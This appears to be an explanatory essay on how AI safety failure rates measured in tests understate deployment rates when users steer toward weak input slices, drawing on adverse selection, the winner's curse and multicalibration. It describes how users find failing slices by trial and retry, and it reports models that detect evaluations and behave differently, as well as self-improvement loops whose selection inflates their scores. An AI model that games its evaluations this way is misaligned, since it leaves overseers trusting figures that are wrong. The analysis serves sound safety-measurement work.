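# How measured AI safety rates hold up when users choose inputs they know will fail

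## How a change in the mix of inputs changes a safety rate

Developers usually test an AI model for safety before they release it, and they often report the result as a percentage. The tester runs the model on hundreds or thousands of inputs (questions, instructions, documents) and counts how often it does something it should not, such as explaining how to build a weapon. The share of inputs on which this happens is the failure rate. The safety rate is one minus the failure rate, so a model that fails on 0.3% of inputs has a safety rate of 99.7%. The same rates can describe a safeguard, which is a filter or monitor around the model meant to stop bad requests or answers.

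A failure rate depends on how the model behaves on each input and on which inputs are in the test. Testers who want the inputs to resemble real use build a representative test set by sampling at random from past traffic or the traffic they expect. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions, and gives the latter wider error bars. Both are averages over a mix of inputs that the tester chose, whereas in deployment users choose the inputs, and some of them want the model to fail.

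The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that judging risk means looking at how different users interact with a system. One of several reasons is arithmetic, because a safety rate can change when the mix of inputs changes.

### The identity

The failure probability r(x) is the chance that the model fails on input x. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail on an input once and pass the next time. The traffic weight w(x) is x's share of deployment traffic divided by its share of the test set. An input that makes up 1% of the test set and 3% of traffic has a weight of 3. Statisticians call w the density ratio. Its average over the test set is always 1, because an input can only gain share if others lose it.

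Now let P(x) be the share of x in the test set and Q(x) its share in deployment, so that w = Q/P. The failure rate in deployment is the sum of Q(x)·r(x) over all inputs. That equals the sum of P(x)·w(x)·r(x), or E[w·r], where E stands for the average over the test mix. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and the average of w is 1. So Cov(w, r) = E[w·r] − E[r], or:

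E[w·r] = E[r] + Cov(w, r)

The left side is the failure rate in deployment and E[r] is the rate measured in the test, so the covariance is the entire error. It is positive exactly when traffic shifts towards inputs that fail more often, which makes the test rate too low. If traffic shifts towards inputs that fail less often, the test rate is too high. Even a large change in the mix leaves the rate the same if it is uncorrelated with failure.

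The identity holds if the failure probability r(x) is the same in the test and in deployment, and if every input that occurs in deployment had some chance of occurring in the test. Without the second condition, w involves a division by zero. That condition can fail when the test is a sample of ordinary traffic, because some attack text looks like nothing an ordinary user would write, and the sample carries no information about it.

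### One weak slice

A slice is a definable part of the input space, such as one language, topic or type of request. Suppose one slice makes up 1% of the test set, and a model fails on 20% of the inputs in that slice and 0.1% of the rest. The measured failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.30%.

| Traffic | Weak slice's share of traffic | Weight of a weak-slice input | Failure rate |
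|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the test | 1% | 1 | 0.30% |
| 2% comes from people who send only weak-slice inputs, the rest keeps the test mix | 2.98% | 2.98 | 0.69% |
| Weak slice grows to 30% | 30% | 30 | 6.07% |

The model is identical in all three rows. The failure rate in the last row is about twenty times the test result, but reaching it takes a dramatic change in who uses the system. The middle row seems more instructive. At the tested rate, a million inputs would produce about 3,000 failures. The deployer gets about 6,900, and 4,000 of those come from the 20,000 inputs sent by steering users. The failure rate for everyone else is still 0.30%, so a survey of ordinary customers would find nothing unusual.

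This middle case is a mixture in which a fraction α of the data comes from a manipulated distribution and 1 − α from the base distribution. Handina and Mazumdar (2024) use the same form in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*. With a mixture, the covariance is α times the gap between the two groups' failure rates. Here that is 2% of 19.7 percentage points, or 0.39 points.

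How much damage steering can do depends on how unevenly the failures are spread, which the average does not show. A model that failed 0.30% of the time on every input would get the same test result as the one above, but no change in the mix could raise its failure rate. *SSP-Bench* (2026) illustrates how much averaging can hide. The strongest and weakest models were 14.1 points apart on a static safety leaderboard, but 47.7 points apart (99.4% and 51.7%) on a benchmark that generates fresh test items. The paper attributes this to the leaderboard averaging tests that measure different things. That is not quite the same as averaging over slices, but it loses information in the same way.

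A bigger test set doesn't help either. It only narrows the error bars around 0.30%, which is the rate for the test set's mix of inputs rather than the users' mix. Survey statisticians use a closely related identity, in which the error of a survey average is the product of three things: the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome, a term that grows as the sampled share of the population shrinks, and the spread of the outcome. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* applies it to a Facebook survey of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States with about 250,000 responses a week. The median correlation was only 0.0079, but the survey's estimate exceeded the official vaccination rate by a median of about 13 percentage points, making it roughly as accurate as a random sample of 15 people.

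Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that this formula applies only to estimating a population average and doesn't account for measurement error. Both objections also apply to the safety identity, which describes an average, ignores how bad each failure is, and assumes the outputs were graded correctly. The vaccination data give some support to the first objection, because the same survey measured week-to-week *changes* far better than levels, with a median effective sample of about 10,000. A safety test with the wrong mix of inputs could likewise track progress from one model version to the next if its bias stayed constant, but the bias will probably change, because people who steer towards failures will look for new ones when the model changes.

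A tester who knows the weights can easily correct for a change in the mix. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), a paper on spotting unsafe inputs, used one calibration sample that contained 1 in 100 of the available unsafe inputs but 1 in 2 of the ordinary safe ones. Unsafe inputs were therefore underrepresented by a factor of 50 relative to safe ones, so the researchers weighted each input by the reciprocal of its group's sampling fraction. They knew the fractions because they had set them. A deployer would need to know the weights before users have chosen their inputs.

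### Adverse selection

Economists call it adverse selection when people who know something the other side has not allowed for change the mix of who or what arrives, leaving that side worse off. The classic treatment, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), is about used cars. An owner who has driven a car for a while knows whether it is any good, but a buyer cannot tell and has to rely on what Akerlof calls a "market statistic", an average for cars of that sort.

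In Akerlof's model, quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so in principle every car should be sold. Average quality is 1, so a buyer who goes by the average might offer 1.5. Only owners who value their cars at less than 1.5 will accept, so the cars the buyer can get have an average quality of 0.75 and are worth about 1.13 to a buyer who pays 1.5. A lower offer doesn't help, because at any price p (up to 2) the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2 and are worth only 0.75p to the buyer, so nobody trades.

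Each car's quality stayed the same, but the buyer took an average that was correct for all cars and applied it to the ones that owners chose to sell. Akerlof finds the same pattern in medical insurance for people over 65, where premiums had risen so high that mainly the least healthy found them worth paying. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared, retells his example of a middleman who lends without knowing the local borrowers and attracts those with poor repayment prospects.

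A deployer who relies on a test rate is in the position of the buyer in Akerlof's market. The test rate corresponds to the market statistic, and users, like sellers, know what they are about to send. The deployer can therefore make the buyer's mistake of assuming that an average will describe what the other side chooses to send. Akerlof's account of market collapse doesn't carry over. His market collapses because good sellers leave as prices fall, which lowers average quality and pushes prices down further. Careful users need not leave a model because other people misuse it.

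Gans (2026) points out another difference in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. In the lemons market, quality varies from one car to the next, whereas an AI model is a single product whose reliability varies from task to task. Gans's illustration is a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. The identity applies here too, with weights of 0.4 and 1.6 and a covariance of 1.8 metres, even though the walker does not seek out the long spans.

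Users who know a system's weak spots can move the rate in either direction, depending on what they want. In Gans's model, an informed user relies on the tool only where it is reliable. A walker with a map of the bridge would therefore use only the 2-metre spans, and the covariance would become −3. So informed users can make a system safer in use than it was in the test. Someone who wants the bridge to give way would use the same map to find the 8-metre spans, and the covariance would be +3.

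### Mechanisms that are easy to confuse with this one

Several other things can make a safety rate wrong, and they need different remedies. To sort them, it helps to let the model's failure probability on a given input differ between the test (r) and deployment (r′). The deployment rate is then E[r] + Cov(w, r) + E[w·(r′ − r)]. Steering changes the rate through the covariance term, while most of the other problems change it through the last term.

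The mix of inputs sometimes changes without anyone intending it, as when a product launches in a new country or the school term starts. *False Floors* (2026), a study of routers (components that decide which of several models should handle a request), deals largely with this kind of drift, from one collection of safety prompts to another. The algebra is the same as for steering, where users deliberately choose inputs they know will fail. But drift can move the failure rate up or down, and a fresh sample of recent traffic will usually reflect the new mix. Steering pushes the rate up, and when the developer fixes one group of failing inputs, the users have a strong incentive to find another.

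Strategic classification is the study of people who alter their own recorded features to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant might rearrange some accounts to raise a credit score while remaining just as likely to default. This changes the relationship between the record and the truth about the person, so a given record no longer indicates the same risk. A user who steers toward inputs that fail need not falsify anything. The distinction is less clear for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, because many of them disguise a forbidden request as something else. The simplest approach is to treat the disguised request as a separate input with its own failure probability.

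A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare this to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. It is no longer hypothetical: according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for that report, some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. This is a change from r to r′ with the weights untouched. (It can happen innocently too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the test.)

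Kovařík and colleagues also set out and criticise a naive safety argument. It assumes that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not want, has a fixed 1% chance of misbehaving on any input. If a model that is as likely as not to be misaligned passes 1,000 tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. They object that a strategic model won't keep its chance of misbehaving fixed. Steering breaks the same assumption even when the model is not strategic, because the chance of misbehaving varies between inputs.

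Training to the test means that the developer has fitted the model to the test items, deliberately or not, so that it fails less often on them than on other inputs of the same kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies related to the concern that safety scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. One remedy for training to the test is to keep the test data secret, as NIST does in a programme that PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* described in July 2026. Secrecy doesn't address steering, because a fresh, secret sample with the old mix of inputs would still give 0.30% for the model in the example.

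### What the steering users have to know

Users who want the model to fail need only one kind of input that fails more often than average, that they can produce at will, and on which a failure gets them something they want. They don't need the test set, the model's internals or a full list of where it fails. In the example, a person who switches from typical inputs to weak-slice inputs goes from a 0.3% chance of a failure to 20%. Someone with only a rough idea of the slice, half of whose inputs land in it, still gets about 10%.

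A user can find the weak slice by trial and error. Random inputs from the test mix fail about once in 330 tries, and two thirds of those failures lie in the weak slice. If the user then tries ten more inputs like the one that failed, about two will fail if that first failure came from the weak slice. (Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a failure by luck alone, which is a separate effect.) Gans shows that learning where a model is reliable can be slow when tasks vary in many ways at once, but that result is about learning all of the model's strong and weak areas. An honest user needs something close to that full knowledge to avoid every weak area, while a steering user needs to find only one that is worth using.

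Most users who want inputs that fail won't have to search for them. Once one person has found and described a weak slice of inputs, the others can copy it. Published results can also help. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, relays the finding that model performance declines in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts. That doesn't establish that safeguards fail there too, but it suggests where to try first. Safety results broken down by slice would help these users more, but deployers need the same figures to work out the failure rate under any mix of inputs other than the one tested.

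## Theory: the winner's curse, from auctions and loans to model testing

The winner's curse is closely related to the mistake Akerlof's used-car buyer makes. It arises when an estimate is right on average over all cases but too favourable in the cases where someone acts on it. Economists analysed it for auctions and then for bank loans. The loan version applies almost unchanged to a user who keeps retrying a prompt, and another version applies to a developer who tests several models and releases the one with the best score.

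### Auctions

In a common-value auction, the thing for sale is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much that is. Drilling rights are the usual example, because the oil under a tract is the same oil whoever pumps it, and each company has only its own experts' estimate. Suppose the true value is V and each of n bidders sees V plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is not. The largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). Stretching the interval to run from −1 to 1 turns this into 2n/(n + 1) − 1, so the highest estimate overshoots by an average of

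(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The winner's average overestimate is 0.33 with two bidders, 0.67 with five and 0.96 with fifty. If all the bidders subtract the same amount from their estimates, the one who overestimated most still wins. When everyone subtracts 0.5, the winner makes money on average against one rival but loses money against four.

A bidder who knows n and the spread of the errors can correct for this by estimating what the tract is worth *given that this bid wins*, which means subtracting at least (n − 1)/(n + 1). To mark down a safety rate in the same way, a deployer would need to know how hard and how well users will search for failures.

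The idea comes from a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who worked for the oil company Arco. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which Arco had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They said a company that wins a tract against 50 others should feel "ill." *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical model, supported their hypothesis and found that it holds much more generally.

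It is less clear whether oil companies really suffered from the winner's curse. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) cites a study that found 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico lost an average of $192,128 each in present value. A second analysis of the same sales used different assumptions and found that the companies made profits, though 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by cutting all their bids. In *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, Kagel (2003) doubts that field data can settle the question. Companies may have expected fewer rivals than turned up, or complained about low returns to get rivals to bid less.

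The laboratory evidence is much better. Kagel and Levin ran auctions with errors like those above, using people who had already taken part in at least one such experiment. In groups of three or four, participants earned an average of $4.32 per auction, when theoretically ideal bidding would have earned $7.48. In groups of six or seven, they lost an average of $0.54, when ideal bidding would have earned $4.82. They should have bid more cautiously against more rivals, but they bid more aggressively. In a similar experiment, managers from construction firms, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students.

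Thaler separates two forms of the curse. In the severe form, the winner loses money; in the mild form, the winner gets less than estimated. The mild form fits safety rates better. A system with a measured safety rate of 99.7% might still be worth deploying if its rate in use is 99.3%, but the deployer will have planned for less than half the failures that occur.

### Loans

With loans, the estimate is a bank's judgement of an applicant, and applicants whom one bank rejects can try the next. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) analyses banks that use independent, imperfect tests. The more banks there are, the more applicants pass at least one test, so the average creditworthiness of those who pass falls. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) gives a formula for the resulting losses.

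Suppose 10% of loan applicants are bad, meaning they will default, and the rest are good, meaning they will repay. Each bank independently accepts 90% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones. If everyone applies once, the banks lend to 81 good applicants and 2 bad ones out of every 100, for a default rate of 2/83, or 2.4%. If rejected applicants keep applying, up to n banks in total, a good one gets a loan with probability 1 − 0.1ⁿ and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

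| Banks each applicant may try | Good applicants who get a loan | Bad applicants who get a loan | Defaults among loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 3.9% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 67% | 7.0% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99% | 9.9% |

Each bank still turns away 80% of the bad applicants it sees, but it sees more of them. There are 9 good applicants for every bad one among first-time applicants, 9 for every 8 bad among those with one rejection, and 9 for every 64 bad among those with two. If everyone may try up to five banks, the bad tenth of applicants file about a quarter of all applications, which gives a bad application a traffic weight of about 2.5. As the number of banks grows, the default rate approaches 10%, the same as if the banks had lent to everyone.

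Shaffer adds that a newly opened bank should do worse than its established rivals, because it also faces a backlog of people all the others have rejected. American data on loan write-offs fit this. In McCombs School of Business' *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers*, Fracassi suggests that a business that other banks have rejected might want to be somewhere with a lot more banks.

### Repeated attempts on a model

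The same arithmetic applies to a user who wants something a model is supposed to refuse. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of working, as in the weak slice of the earlier example, the user has a 67% chance of succeeding within five attempts. A report that gives only the attack success rate per attempt (20%), and not per goal (67%), makes the system look much safer against a persistent user than it is. Even at an ordinary 0.3% failure rate, 100 independent attempts give a 26% chance of at least one failure.

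Five attempts on five different models work the same way if each model has its own independent 20% chance of failing, but no developer sees more than one attempt. By Shaffer's reasoning, a newly released model should also attract a backlog of requests that existing models have refused. Banks have some protection because each application takes time and money, so loan applicants eventually give up. That protection is much weaker for AI models because another prompt takes very little of either.

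These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which can be wrong in several ways. A 20% failure rate might mean that every prompt in the slice causes a failure one time in five, or that one prompt in five always does and the others never do. In the second case, resending the same prompt doesn't help, though trying five different prompts still gives a 67% chance of at least one failure. More generally, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts, 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, rises more and more slowly as r increases, so using an average failure rate overstates the effect of resending when some inputs are much weaker than others. If failure rates in the earlier example differ between the weak slice and the rest but not within either, someone who picks a random input from the test mix and sends it 100 times has about a 10% chance of getting a failure, not the 26% calculated from the average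 rate.

Different models may also make the same mistakes. Shaffer considers banks that all rely on the same credit score, which he calls a common filter. An applicant who fails at one bank then fails at all of them, so shopping around is pointless. With 20 banks, a shared score that is right only 53% of the time produces the same loss rate as independent judgements that are right 90% of the time. If AI models refuse the same requests for the same reasons, switching between them is just as pointless. But a prompt that gets past one model will then get past the others too, which makes a jailbreak more valuable.

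Dependence between attempts can also help the user. Someone who reads a refusal and rewords the request may have a better chance on the second attempt than on the first. But a deployer who suspends accounts after several refusals limits the number of attempts. The calculation that assumes independence is a useful reference point, but the real curve could lie above or below it.

### The optimizer's curse

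The winner's curse arises in an auction when many people estimate the value of one object and the highest bidder wins. Much the same thing happens when one person estimates the values of many objects and picks the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this person should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. On average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best option, which is at least as high as the true value of the option picked.

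Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options, each estimated with an error whose standard deviation is 1. If the options are equally good, the estimate for the winner is too high by 0.85 on average. Their original figures for unequal options were wrong because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper, even though the best option wins 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07. The curse is therefore worst when the options are close in value, although the choice between them also matters least then.

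A developer who tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the best measured safety is in the same position. Let K be the number of versions, s the standard deviation of their true failure rates, and e the standard deviation of the measurement error. If both are normally distributed and the errors are independent, a formula from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, simplifies to:

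expected overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here κ is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four versions and 1.77 for sixteen. Suppose a developer tests sixteen versions on separate samples of 10,000 inputs, and all of them have a true failure rate of 0.30%. Then s is zero, e is about 0.055 percentage points, and the overstatement is about 0.10 points. The winning version will show a failure rate of roughly 0.20%, so even before anyone uses the model, the developer will report a safety rate of 99.8% when the true rate on the same mix of inputs is 99.7%.

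Testing all the versions on the same inputs usually makes this effect smaller, because some of the luck is then common to all of them. Selecting only apparent improvements can make it bigger. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. If a developer keeps such a change only when it scores as an improvement, the score of a kept change is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

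In their experiments, a language model tries to improve itself by rewriting its own instructions. It scores the new versions on a small set of tasks and keeps the best if it beats the current one. The tasks were classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving maths problems, so the scores measure accuracy rather than safety, but the selection step is the same. When this loop used 16 tasks to choose between versions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 separate tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one test that started from instructions that already worked well, loops with 16 tasks showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two kinds of task, while real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

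The problem also affects research on data-driven decisions, such as which patients to treat or where to settle refugees. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported improvements from such methods. All but two had used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions, so the model's errors could make the method look better than it was. The researchers then simulated refugee placement in which no method could beat random assignment, and the standard evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee programmes run from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains are zero, and one of the criticised teams has since produced estimates that avoid the problem.

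### Adding the developer's error to the users' steering

Let m be the failure rate that the developer measured while choosing which version to release. The released model's true failure rate on the test mix is E[r], and its rate in deployment is E[r] + Cov(w, r). Subtracting m gives:

deployment rate − m = (E[r] − m) + Cov(w, r)

The bracketed term is the error from the optimizer's curse, the covariance is the error from users' steering, and the two add up. In the example, the developer measures about 0.20% for a model that actually fails on 0.30% of test inputs. If the model has the weak slice described earlier and steering users send 2% of traffic, steering adds another 0.39 percentage points. The deployment rate is then 0.69%, about three and a half times the measured rate.

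With a million inputs per version instead of 10,000, the optimizer's curse in this example shrinks from 0.10 points to 0.01, but steering still adds 0.39 points.

A developer who uses the same test to predict how many more failures steering will cause will underestimate the number. About two thirds of the model's failures on the test mix lie in the weak slice, so about two thirds of the winner's good luck does too. The winning test would contain around 14 weak-slice failures, when 20 are expected. The test that led the developer to pick this version therefore makes the slice that users will seek out look safer than it is.

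### What the statistical corrections repair

The simplest correction is to test the chosen version again on fresh inputs that weren't used to choose it. This removes the average bias, but not the sampling error. When Hu and Tang tried it with 64 fresh tasks, the average bias of the reported gains disappeared and their typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many of the gains. Measuring low failure rates takes far more data. At a failure rate of 0.30%, a fresh sample of 64 inputs would contain no failures more than 80% of the time.

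A sample stops being fresh once a developer uses its result to choose another version, because the developer is then selecting on it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals with a related case, in which developers have searched over many prompts or configurations and kept a shortlist. Its method repeatedly splits inputs that the search did not use into two parts, chooses from the shortlist by scores on one part, and measures how the choice performs on the other. This estimates how well the choosing rule performs on new data, rather than how well one lucky winner did.

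Fresh inputs do not help if the measurement itself is consistently biased. Bastani and colleagues show that splitting the data can leave large false gains in place, because two predictive models trained on separate halves can share the same bias. In safety testing, an automated grader might similarly miss one kind of harmful answer. Selecting models for good grades would then favour those that give such answers, and the grader would miss them again in a new sample. Human graders, or an automated grader that misses different failures, would be a better check than more inputs.

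Shrinkage needs no new data. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each measurement with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme results towards the average. In the simplest version, the developer multiplies each candidate's distance from the average by s²/(s² + e²). Suppose the sixteen versions average 0.30% but truly differ, with s as large as e. The best one will measure about 0.16%, and shrinkage moves it halfway back to the average, to 0.23%. If the prior is right, the adjusted figure is the expected true rate given everything the developer has seen, so there is no disappointment on average. But the prior can be wrong. When Hu and Tang applied shrinkage to their loops with 16 tasks, it removed most of the overstatement on average, but individual settings were still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points, because all the candidates shared an error that comparing them could not reveal.

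Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, correct the margin of error instead. With sixteen equally good versions, an ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score contains its true rate only about two thirds of the time. One could widen all sixteen intervals, from 1.96 to about 2.95 standard errors on each side, so that there is a 95% chance that they all contain their true rates. But this makes the intervals wider than necessary if most of the versions never had a chance of winning.

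The zoom correction considers every possible set of true rates for the candidates and keeps the sets compatible with the measurements. The winner's interval is the range of its true rate across the remaining sets. The method judges compatibility by giving each candidate a margin of at least half its distance from the best one. Candidates far behind get margins so wide that they use almost none of the permitted 5% error, which leaves nearly all of it for the close competitors. If all the candidates are level, the interval is as wide as the fully cautious one, and if one is far ahead, it approaches the ordinary interval. The method needs a bound on how large the measurement errors can be, but it works however the candidates' errors depend on one another. Unlike testing on fresh data, it lets the developer use every input to choose the winner.

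All of these corrections fix the developer's selection error, E[r] − m, but they leave Cov(w, r) unchanged because users choose their inputs afterward. Fresh inputs still come from the test mix. Shrinkage gives a better estimate of the failure rate on that mix, and the zoom correction gives a valid interval for it.

These methods come closest to covering steering if the developer applies them to slices instead of versions. Intervals that hold for every slice at once would bound the damage from users who move from one listed slice to any other. But the developer would have to list the slices beforehand, and the bound would fail if users found the worst inputs *within* a slice.

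## Theory: what multicalibration guarantees and where it stops

The corrections for the winner's curse give a failure rate for one mix of inputs. Multicalibration instead uses a predictor that gives each input its own failure probability, and requires these probabilities to be right on average within each of many slices of the inputs. A deployer can then average the predictions over whatever inputs users send. If the slices can describe how the mix has changed, this average will be close to the true failure rate, even when users chose their inputs to cause failures.

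### Calibration and multicalibration

Let Y be 1 if the model fails on an input and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(x) be a predicted probability of failure on input x. In practice f could be a small classifier that the developer trains on graded test results. It is calibrated if a share v of the inputs with prediction v really do fail:

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v, for every value v that f takes

Calibration is a weak requirement. In the running example, 20% of inputs fail in a weak slice that makes up 1% of the test set, and 0.1% fail elsewhere. A predictor that gives every input a 0.30% chance of failure is calibrated, because 0.30% of all inputs do fail. Within the weak slice, however, its prediction is too low by a factor of 67.

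Real systems show a milder version of this. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how many records in a table match a criterion. Its calibration was nearly unbiased when averaged over records, but in one test its estimated counts totaled 2.26 times the true total for criteria matching under 1% of records and 0.90 times for criteria matching over 20%.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. They were worried about lenders whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying. The figure may be right on average, so the algorithm is calibrated for that community, but it shuts out the members who would repay. Their remedy is to require calibration on a whole family C of slices, which may overlap:

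|E[Y − v | X ∈ S, f(X) = v]| ≤ α, for every slice S in C and every level v

Here α is the permitted error. The full definition exempts a share α of each slice, because some levels contain too few cases to check. The family could be every slice defined by a combination of four attributes, or every slice that a small decision tree can pick out. Calibration on all possible slices would require perfect predictions, which no small sample can provide.

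A weaker property, multiaccuracy, drops the condition on levels and only requires the average prediction in each slice to be right. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use a version with weights:

|E[c(X)·(Y − f(X))]| ≤ α, for every function c in the family

The function c checks a slice if it equals 1 inside that slice and 0 outside it. Other choices of c can give some inputs more weight than others, as a change in traffic does.

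### The boosting algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such a predictor. It starts with a prediction of 1/2 for every input, although any existing predictor will do. It then compares the average prediction with the average outcome in each slice, at each level. Where the two differ by more than the tolerance, it shifts every prediction in that group by the difference, keeping the results between 0 and 1. Correcting one slice can spoil another that overlaps it, so the algorithm keeps checking until every group passes. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) analyses a general version that corrects the worst violation in each round.

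In the running example, the algorithm starts from 0.30% everywhere. It first checks the weak slice, where 0.30% is 19.7 percentage points too low, and raises the value there to 20%. It then checks everything else, where 0.30% is 0.2 points too high. If the tolerance is below 0.2 points, the algorithm lowers that value to 0.1%, and no further corrections are needed.

The process always ends, at least for multiaccuracy with exact measurements. If a slice has share s of the inputs and its average is off by δ, adding δ to its predictions reduces the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by s·δ². The algorithm only makes corrections larger than α, so if every slice has a share of at least γ, each correction reduces the distance by more than γα². If every prediction starts at 1/2, the initial distance is at most 1/4. Since the distance cannot fall below zero,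 there can be at most 1/(4γα²) corrections. For slices of at least 1% and a tolerance of one percentage point, this limit is 250,000, far more than the example needs.

By the same argument, every correction makes the predictions more accurate overall, but this is not guaranteed with limited data, because the optimizer's curse also affects an algorithm that looks for the slice with the largest measured error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this by adding noise to the answers the algorithm gets from the data, which limits how closely it can fit one sample. The number of graded inputs their proof requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of slices, but it also grows as 1/γ^1.5 and 1/α^5.5. Slices ten times rarer (smaller γ) need about 32 times as much data, and halving the tolerance α takes about 45 times as much.

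Ye and Li's version is closer to normal practice. It fits corrections on one set of inputs, measures the violations on another, and stops once the worst violation is below the tolerance. They find that too many rounds of correction make the predictions less accurate.

### Why the predictions carry over to new traffic

Suppose the deployer takes a random sample of live inputs and averages f over them, without grading any of the outputs. In a large sample, this average is the sum of Q(x)·f(x), which equals E[w·f] by the same step as in the identity for safety rates. The true failure rate in deployment is E[w·Y]. Therefore:

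true rate − average prediction = E[w·Y] − E[w·f] = E[w·(Y − f)]

If w is one of the functions in the audited family, the right side, and therefore the error, is at most α in absolute value. Like the identity, this bound assumes that failure probabilities don't change and that the test could have included every input that appears in deployment.

Kim and colleagues call this property universal adaptability. They compare it with propensity scoring, a standard method in which an analyst estimates the weights for each new population and then reweights the labelled data. A multicalibrated predictor does about as well without anyone estimating w. Nor does w have to be in the family exactly. Since Y − f is never larger than 1 in size, any function c in the family gives the bound

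|E[w·(Y − f)]| ≤ α + E|w − c|

so the guarantee weakens gradually as the real change in traffic moves away from the changes that the family can describe.

If the weak slice grows from 1% to 30% of traffic, its inputs get a weight of 30 and the others get about 0.71. With the constant prediction of 0.30%, E[w·(Y − f)] is 0.01 × 30 × 19.7 − 0.99 × 0.71 × 0.2, or about 5.77 percentage points. The true rate is 6.07%, so the prediction is too low by a factor of 20. The corrected predictor gives the true rate, 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 6.07%. It is also right when 2% of traffic comes from people who send only weak-slice inputs (0.69%), and for any other mix of these two slices.

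Before release, the developer has no live traffic to average over, but can still report the highest predicted rate in any slice, here 20%, as a ceiling for every mix of the listed slices. This ceiling may be too high to be useful if some tiny slice fails most of the time.

Predicting the failure rate more accurately doesn't make the model safer. With 30% of traffic in the weak slice, a million inputs produce 60,700 failures whether the deployer predicted 3,000 or 60,700. Reducing that number requires a separate step, such as retraining the model or blocking the slice, though a correct estimate helps the deployer decide whether that step is worth taking.

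### An experiment with survey data

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys linked to death records. The first covers 20,050 adults and deliberately includes more people from some groups than a random sample would. The second, which served as the target, covers 19,738 adults. Using outcomes only from the first survey, they estimated the share of people in the second who died within 15 years. The 15-year death rate was 27.67% in the first survey and 17.57% in the second, partly because people aged 75 and over made up 13.69% of the first and 6.75% of the second.

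The table gives the errors in percentage points, ignoring their direction. A random forest is a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees.

| Group | True rate | First survey's average | Propensity scoring | Random forest | Multicalibrated random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57% | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Women | 16.48% | 8.63 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| White | 18.70% | 18.55 | 3.53 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
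| Hispanic | 10.18% | 8.20 | 1.73 | 2.91 | 1.55 |
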